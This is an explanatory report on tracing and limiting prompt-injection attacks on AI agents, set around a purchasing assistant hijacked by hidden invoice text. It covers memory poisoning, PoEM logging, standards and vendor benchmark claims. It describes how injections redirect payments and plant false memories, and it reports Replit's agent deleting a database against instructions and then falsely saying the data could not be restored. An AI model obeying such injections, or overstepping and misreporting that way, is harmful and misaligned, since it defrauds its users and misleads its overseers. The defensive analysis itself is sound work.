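An employee may have asked for one thing while an invoice contained instructions for another. Two industry coalitions want logs to separate what a person intended from what an agent did, according to Kotz in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

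### Why a shared login hides an attack

The quickest way to connect the purchasing assistant to the bank is to give it an employee's login, say Meyer's. The bank's records would then show a payment by Meyer whether she made it herself, the assistant made it as she intended, or a hidden request in an invoice hijacked the assistant. The company might blame Meyer for a fraud she knew nothing about, and a dishonest employee could blame the assistant for their own theft.

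NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, says people commonly give agents their own credentials in this way. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account causes the same confusion, even if nobody shares a password. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction if that person later denies it. Official guidance similarly warns that a compromised agent could approve payments while appearing legitimate in audit logs, according to the trade site Enterprise Security Tech.

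If the assistant had its own account, the records would show that the assistant made the payment, but not who had asked for it.

### Credentials that name the user and the agent

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without their password. An authorisation server issues the program a token, a piece of data (usually signed) that the program presents to the service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a way to trade one token for another. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token can name both the agent and the user, whereas in impersonation the service cannot tell the two apart.

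For the purchasing assistant, delegation could work as follows:

1. Meyer signs in and receives a token that identifies her.
2. The assistant's software sends the authorisation server Meyer's token and another that identifies the assistant.
3. The server checks both tokens. Meyer's token may have a field called `may_act`, which states who is allowed to act for her.
4. The server issues a new token for the payment service.

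The new token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "sub": "meyer@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-assistant-07" },
  "scope": "pay-matched-invoices",
  "exp": 1791365400
}
```

Here `iss` is the server that issued the token and `aud` is the service meant to accept it. The `sub` field identifies Meyer, and `act` identifies the assistant acting for her. The `scope` field defines what the assistant may do, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970, here 09:30 UTC on 7 October 2026. The payment service can record both names with each payment.

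To request delegation, the software has to send both Meyer's token and the assistant's. If it sends only Meyer's, the new token can only support impersonation. Even if it sends both, the new token may not name both Meyer and the assistant, so the assistant's payment tool should refuse any token without an `act` field. The new token should also have a short lifetime, because cancelling Meyer's original token does not necessarily cancel it. One example in the standard uses a token that lasts a minute.

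If the assistant passes work to a second agent, the server can record the chain by nesting one `act` field inside another. The payment service must base its decision on the current agent and the token's main fields, and treat earlier agents as information only.

The names in a token are good evidence of who acted only if nobody else can use the token. NIST points out that a bearer token works for anyone who holds it, so a criminal who copied one could make payments that would be logged as the assistant's. Newer methods also require the agent to prove it holds a secret key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards to agents. It requires each agent to have a unique identifier and, like OpenAI's guide, calls for credentials that expire and stay out of the model's reach.

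These proposals are still being developed. A working group of the IETF, the internet standards body, has adopted the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* and replaced it with a successor, according to the draft's IETF status page. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards provide the `act` field but no consistent way to use it for agents across different kinds of token. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, writes that current methods do not adequately handle authority that agents pass on repeatedly, often between organisations.

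NIST is still consulting on agent identity and authorisation. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs and how to bind their actions to a person's authorisation. They received more than 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for super intelligence), still invites comments.

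Even a perfect token would not reveal an injection, because a hijacked assistant presents the same valid token as one working properly. To find the invoice that carried the injection, the company needs a log of what the assistant read.

### What the log should contain

David C advises companies to log enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. Booth and colleagues also want to track where prompts and data came from. For the purchasing assistant, the log could contain the following:

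| Record | Details to keep |
|---|---|
| Task | The person who authorised it, their exact instruction and the time |
| Agent | Its identifier, the model version, the standing instructions and the available tools |
| Credential | The token's identifier, scope and expiry, but never the token itself |
| Input | The text as the model received it, the original file, its source and its provenance label |
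| Memory | Every saved note that the agent read or wrote, with the note's source |
| Tool call | The exact parameters and the result |
| Refusal | The parameters of the blocked call and the rule that blocked it |
| Approval | Who approved the action, when, and what the screen showed them |

The company needs both the original file and the extracted text, because a request hidden by its colour may be visible only in the extracted text. The record of what the approver saw can also reveal a misleading description.

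Ordinary software should write these records. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could verifiably log their intent as well as their actions, but a model's account of its own intent is weak evidence, because an attacker who can influence the model's actions may also influence its explanation.

### How hash-chaining exposes changes

An attacker or a dishonest employee may try to alter the log afterwards. Hash-chaining makes such changes detectable. Each entry carries a short code calculated from its contents, the previous entry's code and a secret key:

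mᵢ = HMACₖ(eᵢ ∥ mᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, mᵢ is its code, k is the key, and ∥ joins two pieces of data. HMAC is a standard function for calculating such codes. In practice, changing even one digit of eᵢ produces a different code, and nobody can calculate the correct one without the key.

If someone changes the account number in entry 414, the code stored with that entry no longer matches its contents. Replacing the code would require the key and would also break the link to entry 415, whose code depends on the old one.

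Anyone who has the key can rewrite the whole chain. Deleting the most recent entries is easier, because the shorter chain is still valid. The company can detect both by regularly sending the latest code to a system that the log's administrators do not control.

Hash-chaining cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. If the assistant writes "delivery checked" without checking the delivery, the chain preserves the false statement just as it would a true one. The entry is better evidence if the software that performs the check writes it.

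### Reconstructing the fraudulent payment

Suppose the company keeps this log but has not yet restricted payments to registered accounts. An invoice with a hidden request arrives, and the assistant pays the attacker. The relevant part of the log might look like this:

| Entry | Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 | 09:00:00 | Task | Meyer: "Pay today's invoices that match an order." Assistant 07, token valid until 09:30 |
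| 411 | 09:14:02 | Input | Email 118, from outside, untrusted, with the extracted text of the invoice |
| 412 | 09:14:05 | Order lookup | Order 7731: Acme, €4,800, account ending 20 |
| 413 | 09:14:08 | Refusal | Change Acme's account to one ending 93. The assistant may not edit supplier records |
| 414 | 09:14:11 | Payment | Order 7731, €4,800, account ending 93. Accepted by the bank |

Three weeks later, Acme complains that it has not received the money. An investigator searches for the order number and finds entry 414. The account in that entry differs from the one in entry 412, and a search for the new account number leads to the extracted text of email 118. The invoice looks normal on screen, but the extracted text contains a request to use the new account. Entry 410 shows that Meyer asked only for matching invoices to be paid and did not mention this account.

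This is strong evidence that the email caused the payment, but the log shows only what the model had read, not which sentence changed its output. The investigator can test this explanation by running the same agent version in an isolated environment, several times with the hidden request and several times without it, because a model's output can vary. If the assistant had read the whole day's email in one context window, any of the 117 earlier emails could also have contributed to the payment. Using a fresh context window for each supplier leaves far fewer emails to investigate.

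The investigator can then search for other payments to the same account and other emails with the same wording. The log may not identify the attacker, who could have used a stolen mailbox.

### Planted text that acts weeks later

Tracing is harder when the assistant has a long-term memory, meaning notes that its software saves and inserts into later context windows. A memory poisoning attack plants a false note there. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, which Faizan wrote for the security firm Forcepoint, describes a travel assistant that reads a web page with hidden text presenting ABC Travel Support as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, when a user asks about a cancelled flight, it recommends the attacker's company.

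Faizan's demonstration is a short simulation that uses fixed text patterns instead of a language model. It shows how the attack works, but not how often a real agent would save or follow such a note. Faizan calls the example a concept, although Forcepoint advertises the attack as "Working Exploits, Not Theory". TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that memory poisoning has worked against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

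Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports numerous real-world attempts to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories. In its illustrative example, a finance director clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog, and the click plants a note praising a cloud supplier in the assistant's memory. Weeks later, the assistant recommends that supplier, and the company commits millions to a contract.

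An injected instruction in a March invoice could similarly make the purchasing assistant save a note that Acme's deliveries need no further checks. If the assistant approved an inflated Acme invoice in May, that month's inputs would contain no injection. The investigator would have to find the note among the memories the assistant read in May and trace it back to March. If the company deleted its logs after 30 days, the original invoice text would be gone. The company should therefore keep the source of each memory for at least as long as the assistant can use that memory.

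Faizan proposes storing each memory with its source, its creation date and whether the user confirmed it, which would help an investigator. He also proposes a risk score, which is less convincing. In the simulation, an unconfirmed memory scores 25 points, plus 25 for each category of suspicious words it contains, and the agent rejects it at 50. The agent would therefore reject a harmless unconfirmed note containing the word "booking", but not a malicious one that avoided the listed words and so scored only 25.

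### Checking whether a safety step really happened

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026), an August preprint that has not been peer reviewed, addresses false notes that claim a safety check is complete. In its system, PoEM, the trusted software that carries out the agent's actions adds an entry to a hash-chained log whenever it runs a check. If the agent proposes to skip the check for a particular invoice, PoEM ignores the wording of the note and looks for a log entry for the same check and invoice. If it finds none, or the chain is broken, it makes the agent run the check.

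The tests covered three scenarios: adding a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase. The attacker controlled a plugin with permission to write to the agent's memory, and reworded the false notes to avoid SENTINEL, an earlier filter that looks for suspicious phrases. The table gives the attack success rate and the share of legitimate skips that each defence preserved, both in per cent.

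| Defence | Attacks, GPT-4o | Attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Legitimate skips, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 44 | 100 |
| SENTINEL | 99 | 43 | 67 |
| Rejecting unusual notes | 85 | 43 | 100 |
| Requiring a valid signature | 99 | 44 | 100 |
| Always running the check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoEM | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Signatures gave no protection because the plugin was an authorised writer and its false notes had valid signatures. A signature can show who wrote an entry but, like hash-chaining, cannot show whether the entry is true.

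PoEM also resisted attempts to forge a log entry, to reuse an entry about a different subject, and to claim that a source was exempt from checking. With 1,000 entries, looking up a check took about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for a call to the model. But always running the check was just as secure, and it is simpler. If comparing an invoice with the delivery record takes only a moment, the purchasing company should do it every time. PoEM is more useful when checks are slow or expensive.

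Rahman and Kim found that the attack worked better on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the smaller Llama model, and they conclude that the threat grows as models become more capable. Three models are too few to establish that trend, and all three are well behind those of 2026.

PoEM protects only the decisions that developers connect to it. It would not stop the travel assistant from recommending a false provider unless the software required a check of the provider first. An old entry also still lets the software skip a check after the underlying data has changed, so entries need an expiry date. The published format records that a check ran but has no field for its result. A company using PoEM for invoices should add a result field. Otherwise, the software could skip the next check of an invoice even if the previous check found an overcharge.

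### Failed calls as an early warning

David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. In entry 413, for example, the assistant tried to change a supplier's account three seconds before it paid the attacker. An employee could not have responded in time, but software could have suspended payments as soon as it refused the change.

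Many failed calls have innocent causes, such as a temporary service outage. NIST notes that agents may also try several routes to a goal when nobody is attacking them. The company's response should therefore depend on the type of failure. One attempt to change a supplier's account justifies a pause, while failed order lookups may matter only if they become unusually frequent.

Failed calls also don't give warning of every attack. If the model ignores an injection, there may be no failed call, so the attacker can try again unnoticed. An injection that uses only permitted calls doesn't cause a failed call either, and an attacker who has rehearsed on a similar system may succeed the first time.

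### The privacy cost and the limits of attribution

A full log puts suppliers' bank details, confidential prices and employees' messages in one place, which makes it valuable to a thief. NIST warns that credentials often end up unprotected in logs. Jones and colleagues recommend putting only the necessary data in tokens, and sometimes using a pseudonym for the user. The company could log a number instead of each employee's name and keep the list matching numbers to names elsewhere.

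An organisation could also store invoices and emails in a separate encrypted archive and put only a code for each document in the hash chain. It could then delete a document without breaking the chain, subject to any legal duty to keep records. The codes should depend on a secret key, because otherwise someone could identify a short value, such as an account number, by calculating the code for every possible value. Deletion protects privacy but removes evidence, since an investigator who has only the code cannot recover the injected text. Any AI model that helps search the log must also have limited access to tools, because the log contains the attacker's instructions.

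Tracing actions does not stop a hijacked assistant from making a payment, but it may deter employees and registered suppliers, who know the company can identify them. It is unlikely to deter a stranger using a stolen mailbox. After an attack, the log helps the company find every affected payment, cancel those still on hold and delete false notes from the assistant's memory.

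## What published standards require and how to test for it

Published standards support human oversight, logging and limits on an agent's powers. They do not specify how much a deceived purchasing assistant may lose or how quickly someone must notice. The company has to set those figures itself and then test whether its system meets them.

### ETSI's baseline standard

The most detailed requirements are in EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI. It succeeds the specification TS 104 223, which David C used to organise his advice on prompt injection. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards.

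That deadline applied to the standards bodies, not to companies. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind the standard. A company can follow the standard voluntarily or agree to it in a contract. In the text, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to comply, and "should" marks a recommendation.

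ETSI gives separate duties to developers, who create or adapt an AI system, and system operators, who deploy it. The purchasing company is an operator, and also a developer if it built the assistant around a model it bought. Its main duties would be these:

- It shall give the assistant only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and assess their risks.
- It should make human oversight possible. If it relies on oversight to control a risk, it shall also build and verify the technical measures that support it.
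- It shall log system and user actions so that it can investigate incidents.
- It shall create, test and maintain plans for managing incidents and recovering from them.

Developers shall also tell operators about security threats they cannot resolve, and operators shall tell users. Prompt injection is such a threat, so the model's developer would have to disclose it to the company, and the company would have to warn its employees.

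The introduction to ETSI's standard lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but none of the provisions mention it by name. Their example attacks for threat modelling are data poisoning, which corrupts training data, and two attacks that reveal information about that data. A company could model all three attacks without considering an invoice that contains malicious instructions.

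### OWASP's lists

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, released a Top 10 of risks for agentic applications. One of the project's leaders called it practical guidance based on real attacks (quoted in OWASP, 2025). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives the first risk as agent goal hijack, in which malicious content changes what an agent is trying to do. The second is the misuse of legitimate tools, sometimes because the agent has too many privileges, and the third is the abuse of inherited credentials. A company can use the list to decide what to test, but the list doesn't define what counts as a pass.

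OWASP followed it in June 2026 with *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that the OWASP document links prompt injection to six of the ten categories. It also describes a 2025 incident that involved no attack. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database after users had told it to change nothing, then falsely reported that they could not restore the data. An attacker could have exploited the same permissions, so a control that blocked the deletion would have protected against both the agent's error and an attack.

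OWASP keeps a separate list for language-model applications, which it updated on 4 August 2026. Prompt injection is still first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded incidents. According to Cyber Security News, OWASP's central advice is to design the surrounding application to contain the damage, rather than try to build a model that nobody can fool.

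### NIST's work on agents

NIST plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to single agents and to groups of agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both as proposed. The only outline posted there covers predictive AI. (Federal agencies now have to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

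NIST's work on identity is further along. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Booth (2026) published on 27 October with colleagues from NIST and MITRE, sets out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved as the stakes rise, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. An agent's permissions should also be separate from its decisions about what to try, and this separation is the basis of action-level control. NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

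In an August post on agent identity, NIST warned that users who are asked for frequent approvals may start approving requests by reflex, according to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT. NIST pointed instead to work on a "flight plan", a range of actions that someone approves in advance.

None of this is binding regulation, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement standards and what supervisors expect. A company also has to check which failures a document covers. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for AI incidents in October 2026, but their core definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection because it classes those actions as instructed.

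### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is law, but the three articles most relevant to agents apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that people can oversee them effectively, interrupt them and stay aware of the tendency to over-trust their output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's outputs. The article also mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which plausibly include prompt injections.

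These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Even then they probably won't cover the purchasing assistant, because paying suppliers is not a listed use. Recruitment is a listed use, so a system that screened CVs to choose candidates for interview would normally be high-risk. David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview.

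| Source | Binding | Bounded | Reviewable | Attributable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI | No | Only the permissions the function requires | Oversight recommended, with verified measures if the company relies on it | Logs of system and user actions |
| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | No | Names tool misuse through excess privilege as a risk | No pass mark for review | Names abuse of inherited credentials as a risk |
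| NIST's identity principles | No | Minimal, temporary and revocable access | People involved as the stakes rise | A separate identity for each agent and a tamper-evident record |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems from the dates above | Resilience to manipulation, but no cap on effects | Effective oversight and a way to interrupt the system | Automatic event logs |

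### Requirements too vague to test

ETSI requires developers and operators to design AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but it does not specify the attacks, the number of attempts or the acceptable success rate. The result can depend on which attacks are used. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack, but many adaptive attacks got past it. A company could cite the fixed-attack result as evidence that it had met the requirement. It could make the same argument about the "appropriate" level of cybersecurity in Article 15.

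Whether a tool meets the permissions rule depends on how the company describes the assistant's function. An unlimited payment tool arguably meets it if the function is "pay suppliers", but clearly does not if the function is "pay invoices that match an open order, up to €5,000 each". ETSI's logging rule has a similar gap, because a log could record that the assistant made a payment at 09:14 but not which email it had just read.

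A standard that covers every kind of AI system has to be somewhat vague, and ETSI has published separate guidance, TS 104 216, on assessing conformance. The requirement to test a recovery plan is already fairly concrete. For most of the other requirements, the company has to add an amount, a time limit or a list of records before a test can show a failure.

### Treating every output as the attacker's choice

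In the central test for bounded action, the tester assumes David C's worst case, in which the attacker chooses everything the model writes. The tester then checks what the surrounding software would still allow.

The company can run this test on a copy of the system connected to a simulated bank. It replaces the model with a program that outputs whatever the tester wants, and leaves the payment service, permissions, memory, approval screen and display as they are in normal use. The tester knows all the rules and tries to cause the largest possible loss. The assistant passes if:

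max L(o) ≤ B, over every possible sequence of outputs o

Here L(o) is the loss after the software has handled the outputs, and B is the limit the company has set, such as €40,000. Unlike an attack success rate, the test checks the worst result any attack could produce, so it doesn't matter how the attacker manipulated the model.

Nobody can try every sequence. But the rules are short pieces of ordinary code, so the tester can read them and then try values on both sides of each limit. For the purchasing assistant, the tests could include:

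| Output the tester supplies | Result the company should require |
|---|---|
| A payment to an unregistered account | The payment service refuses it |
| A payment of €5,000.01, or several smaller ones for the same invoice | The service holds them for an employee |
| Many payments at the same moment, or on both sides of midnight | The total never exceeds €20,000 in any 24 hours |
| A negative amount, or "5.000" meaning five thousand | The service refuses it and leaves the running total unchanged |
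| A request to register a supplier, raise a cap or shorten a hold | The service refuses it |
| An answer with an image whose web address contains Acme's prices | The display does not contact the address |
| A saved note that Acme's deliveries need no checks | The checks still run |
| A false description of a payment awaiting approval | The employee sees the real payee and amount |

The negative amount is there because a poorly written program might subtract it from the day's total, which would allow more payments. The image uses the same route as EchoLeak.

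The test also shows the residual risk, such as the €40,000 that registered suppliers could still wrongly receive.

An assistant protected only by a filter and a well-trained model fails the test immediately, even if attacks on that model rarely succeed. A company may still accept the low probability of a successful attack for a low-stakes task, but the assistant's actions are not bounded.

The test is too strict for designs such as CaMeL, in which the planning model never reads untrusted content. For these designs, the tester should first check that the planning model is in fact isolated from that content, then control only the outputs of the model that reads it. In Progent, a model can propose new rules after the agent has read an attacker's text, so the tester should control those proposals too. If the software approves them automatically, the tester can use them to give the agent access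 to every tool.

The test does not rely on the assistant's model, so its result still holds if the model is replaced with a newer one. Adding a tool or changing a setting does invalidate the result, and ETSI requires a new risk assessment whenever someone introduces or updates a setting.

### Testing review and records

Reviewable action depends on people, so the company has to test its employees as well as its software. It can plant false payments in the approval queue, with a safeguard that prevents them from reaching the bank, and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose the company wants good evidence that reviewers catch at least 90%. A reviewer who caught exactly 90% would get through n planted payments without a miss with probability:

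0.9ⁿ

This falls below 5% at n = 29, so the company needs 29 catches in a row. At one planted payment a week, that would take more than six months. Planting payments more often would make fraud seem more common than it is and keep reviewers unusually alert.

The €40,000 cap also depends on the company being able to stop a takeover within two days. To test this, the company can simulate a takeover without warning, preferably before a holiday weekend, and measure the time until none of the assistant's credentials can make a payment. If that takes three days, the real maximum is €60,000.

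To test whether actions can be attributed, a tester can plant a harmless, marked instruction in an invoice and give an investigator only the resulting payment. Within a set time, such as an hour, the investigator should be able to identify the person who authorised the task, the agent and its version, the credential, and the invoice. The tester should also alter one log entry and delete the latest ten to check whether the company notices both changes.

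### Why action-level controls need adaptive tests

Deterministic rules can have bugs, as the flaws in Cursor and Codex showed, and the software around them may rely on a model or a person that an attacker can mislead. Narisetty and colleagues object that researchers have tested such defences mainly on fixed benchmarks, whose attacks were written before the defence existed. Filters and trained models also did well on such benchmarks, but failed when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to them. Narisetty and colleagues argue that a good score on a fixed benchmark cannot show whether action-level controls would fail in the same way, though they do not claim that the controls would.

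In one proposed test, an attacker who knows the policy tries to optimise the wording of an injection, fake the source of data, persuade a user to endorse something harmful and find side channels. Besides attack success, testers should measure how many tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks for endorsement and how much the control slows it down.

Narisetty and colleagues then tried a small version on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a model writes for the task. Both the agent and the rule-writer ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers took the first eight user tasks in three of AgentDojo's settings, paired each with every attacker goal, and ran the whole study three times. In their adaptive attack, they described the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step, hoping the rule-writer would permit it. The table gives average attack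 success rates in per cent.

| Setting | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Office work | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Progent clearly reduced the success of the fixed attack. The result for the adaptive attack is harder to interpret. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the attack may have been weak. They did not test it on the undefended agent, which would have helped to show whether Progent or the wording explains the result.

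No attack succeeded in the office setting even without a defence, so that setting provides no evidence about security. Progent still cut the share of office tasks completed under attack from 56.3% to 28.5%. Across all three settings the share fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and in the defended runs the system made about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same few tasks with the same model, so they are weak evidence about other agents. The work is not peer-reviewed, and the researchers' company, LaunchSafe, bases its own security tools on this kind of defence. The researchers did not try an attack optimised with access to the model's internals, or one that uses only actions the rules already permit. The second kind of attack could make the purchasing assistant pay the wrong registered supplier. The attacker-chosen-output test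 can reveal this problem without a successful injection, because the tester writes the tool call directly.

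## How to assess a vendor's claim about injection defence

The purchasing company can test its own payment service, but it relies largely on vendors for evidence of how well a model resists injection. A vendor's figure can be accurate and still mislead a buyer who doesn't know which attacks the vendor used, how many attempts it allowed, or which safeguards were on.

### Astra's 99.79% and 8.5%

OpenAI reports two results for GPT-6 Astra that seem hard to reconcile. In its own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time.

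Part of the gap comes from the units. The 99.79% is an average over single queries, so 0.21% of attacks succeeded. If 15 independent attempts each had that chance, the probability of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 0.031

That is 3.1%, still well below 8.5%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the attacks. OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, the automated attacker it also used to train Astra, while Gray Swan's attacks came from people competing for prizes. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in training. It does not mention a similar precaution for the injection test.

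The measured improvement also depends on the test. From Sol to Astra, the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 on OpenAI's test but only about 3 on Gray Swan's. The two tests' results differ even more for the smaller GPT-5.6 models. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, combining OpenAI's rates, from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), with Gray Swan results that Anthropic published.

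| Model | OpenAI's test, average attempt | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94 | 43.9 |

Luna was the most resistant of the three on OpenAI's test and the least resistant on Gray Swan's. The number of attempts is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. A more likely reason is that training on GPT-Red's attacks protects a model best against GPT-Red. The purchasing company should give more weight to the Gray Swan result, because fraudsters who email the company will not be using GPT-Red.

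A buyer should also check which kind of injection a figure covers. Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, but that rate is of little use to a company whose users are its own employees and whose attackers hide instructions in the invoices they send.

### Two reports of the same benchmark

Sol's attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark is 20.0% in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 and 27.0% in OpenAI's report on Astra. OpenAI's figure is probably higher mainly because its test set also included attacks from the second quarter of 2026. These newer attacks seem harder to resist, since Opus 5's rate more than doubled when Anthropic later added second-quarter attacks. Differences in safeguards may also have contributed, but OpenAI does not state which ones were on when it tested Sol.

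The choice of attacks affects comparisons between companies. Anthropic reported that attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5, which was true of the first-quarter attacks. With second-quarter attacks included, the success rate is 27.0% against Sol and 4.8% against Opus 5, less than six times as high. The closest comparison with Astra is 4.8% for Opus 5 without injection safeguards and 8.5% for Astra with them. This suggests that Opus 5 resists these attacks better than Astra, but the tests were run separately, so they cannot establish by how much.

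### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder covered this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but the article explains that the result holds only with auto mode on.

Each scenario was a web environment containing an attack by professional red-teamers, people who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Anthropic selected environments in which the model was certain to see the attack, allowed ten attempts in each, and used a program to check whether the attack worked. The model ran inside Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products. With auto mode on, a filter checked incoming text and a classifier could block dangerous tool calls. The table shows results for models that reasoned before acting.

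| Model | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards (%) | Scenarios broken without safeguards | Scenarios broken with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

With auto mode, attackers also broke none of the scenarios against Mythos 5, compared with more than half without it. The zero is therefore better evidence for auto mode than for Opus 5. Anthropic did not report results for Cowork with the filter but without the classifier. A company that builds its own agent through Anthropic's API may get neither safeguard. VentureBeat warned buyers that Opus 4.8 came without them through the API. If the purchasing assistant browsed websites without these safeguards, 3.70% would be a better starting estimate than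 zero.

The attacks also seem to be older than Opus 5. The results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards match those in its card from May, so Anthropic apparently reused the scenarios. Anthropic explained in that card that the red-teamers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and that the attacks might miss weaknesses specific to other models. An attack adapted to Opus 5 and auto mode would be a harder test.

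Even with suitable attacks, 129 scenarios cannot establish a rate of zero. Let p be the true share of scenarios that an attacker can break within ten attempts. The chance of seeing no successes in 129 randomly chosen scenarios is (1 − p)¹²⁹. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹²⁹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.023

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. At that rate, 50 independent campaigns of ten attempts each would have a 69% chance of at least one success.

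The calculation treats the scenarios as a random sample of those the company will face, but Anthropic selected them for the quality of their attacks. The real rate may be lower as a result, or higher if attackers adapt. The company also cannot tighten the bound by counting all 1,290 attempts, because ten attempts at one scenario are not independent tests.

The success rate of attacks on Anthropic's models in coding tests did not stay at zero when Anthropic used a stronger attacker. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed. By May, Gray Swan's Shade attacker needed further training to find any successful attacks against Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic then had Gray Swan train a stronger version, which succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 57.5% of the coding scenarios within 200 attempts. Anthropic deserves credit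 for replacing the weaker attacker, since it could have kept reporting zero.

Short claims about a model leave out most of these conditions. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate of the models Anthropic compared on Gray Swan's benchmark. But without safeguards, Sonnet 5 resisted injection better in the browser tests and slightly better in the coding tests. Anthropic had also announced that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark, but attackers hijacked it in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios.

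### Opus 4.8 on four surfaces

Vendors use the word "surface" for a kind of environment where an agent works. The card for Opus 4.8 gives widely varying results for four surfaces. The figures below are attack success rates in per cent, with reasoning on.

| Surface | Scenarios | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 19 | 100 | 9.6 | – |
| Coding | 40 | 1 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
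| Coding | 40 | 200 | 57.5 | 37.5 |
| Operating a computer | 14 | 1 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Operating a computer | 14 | 200 | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Browser | 129 | 1 | 31.5 | 0.5 |
| Browser | 129 | 10 | 62.8 | 3.9 |

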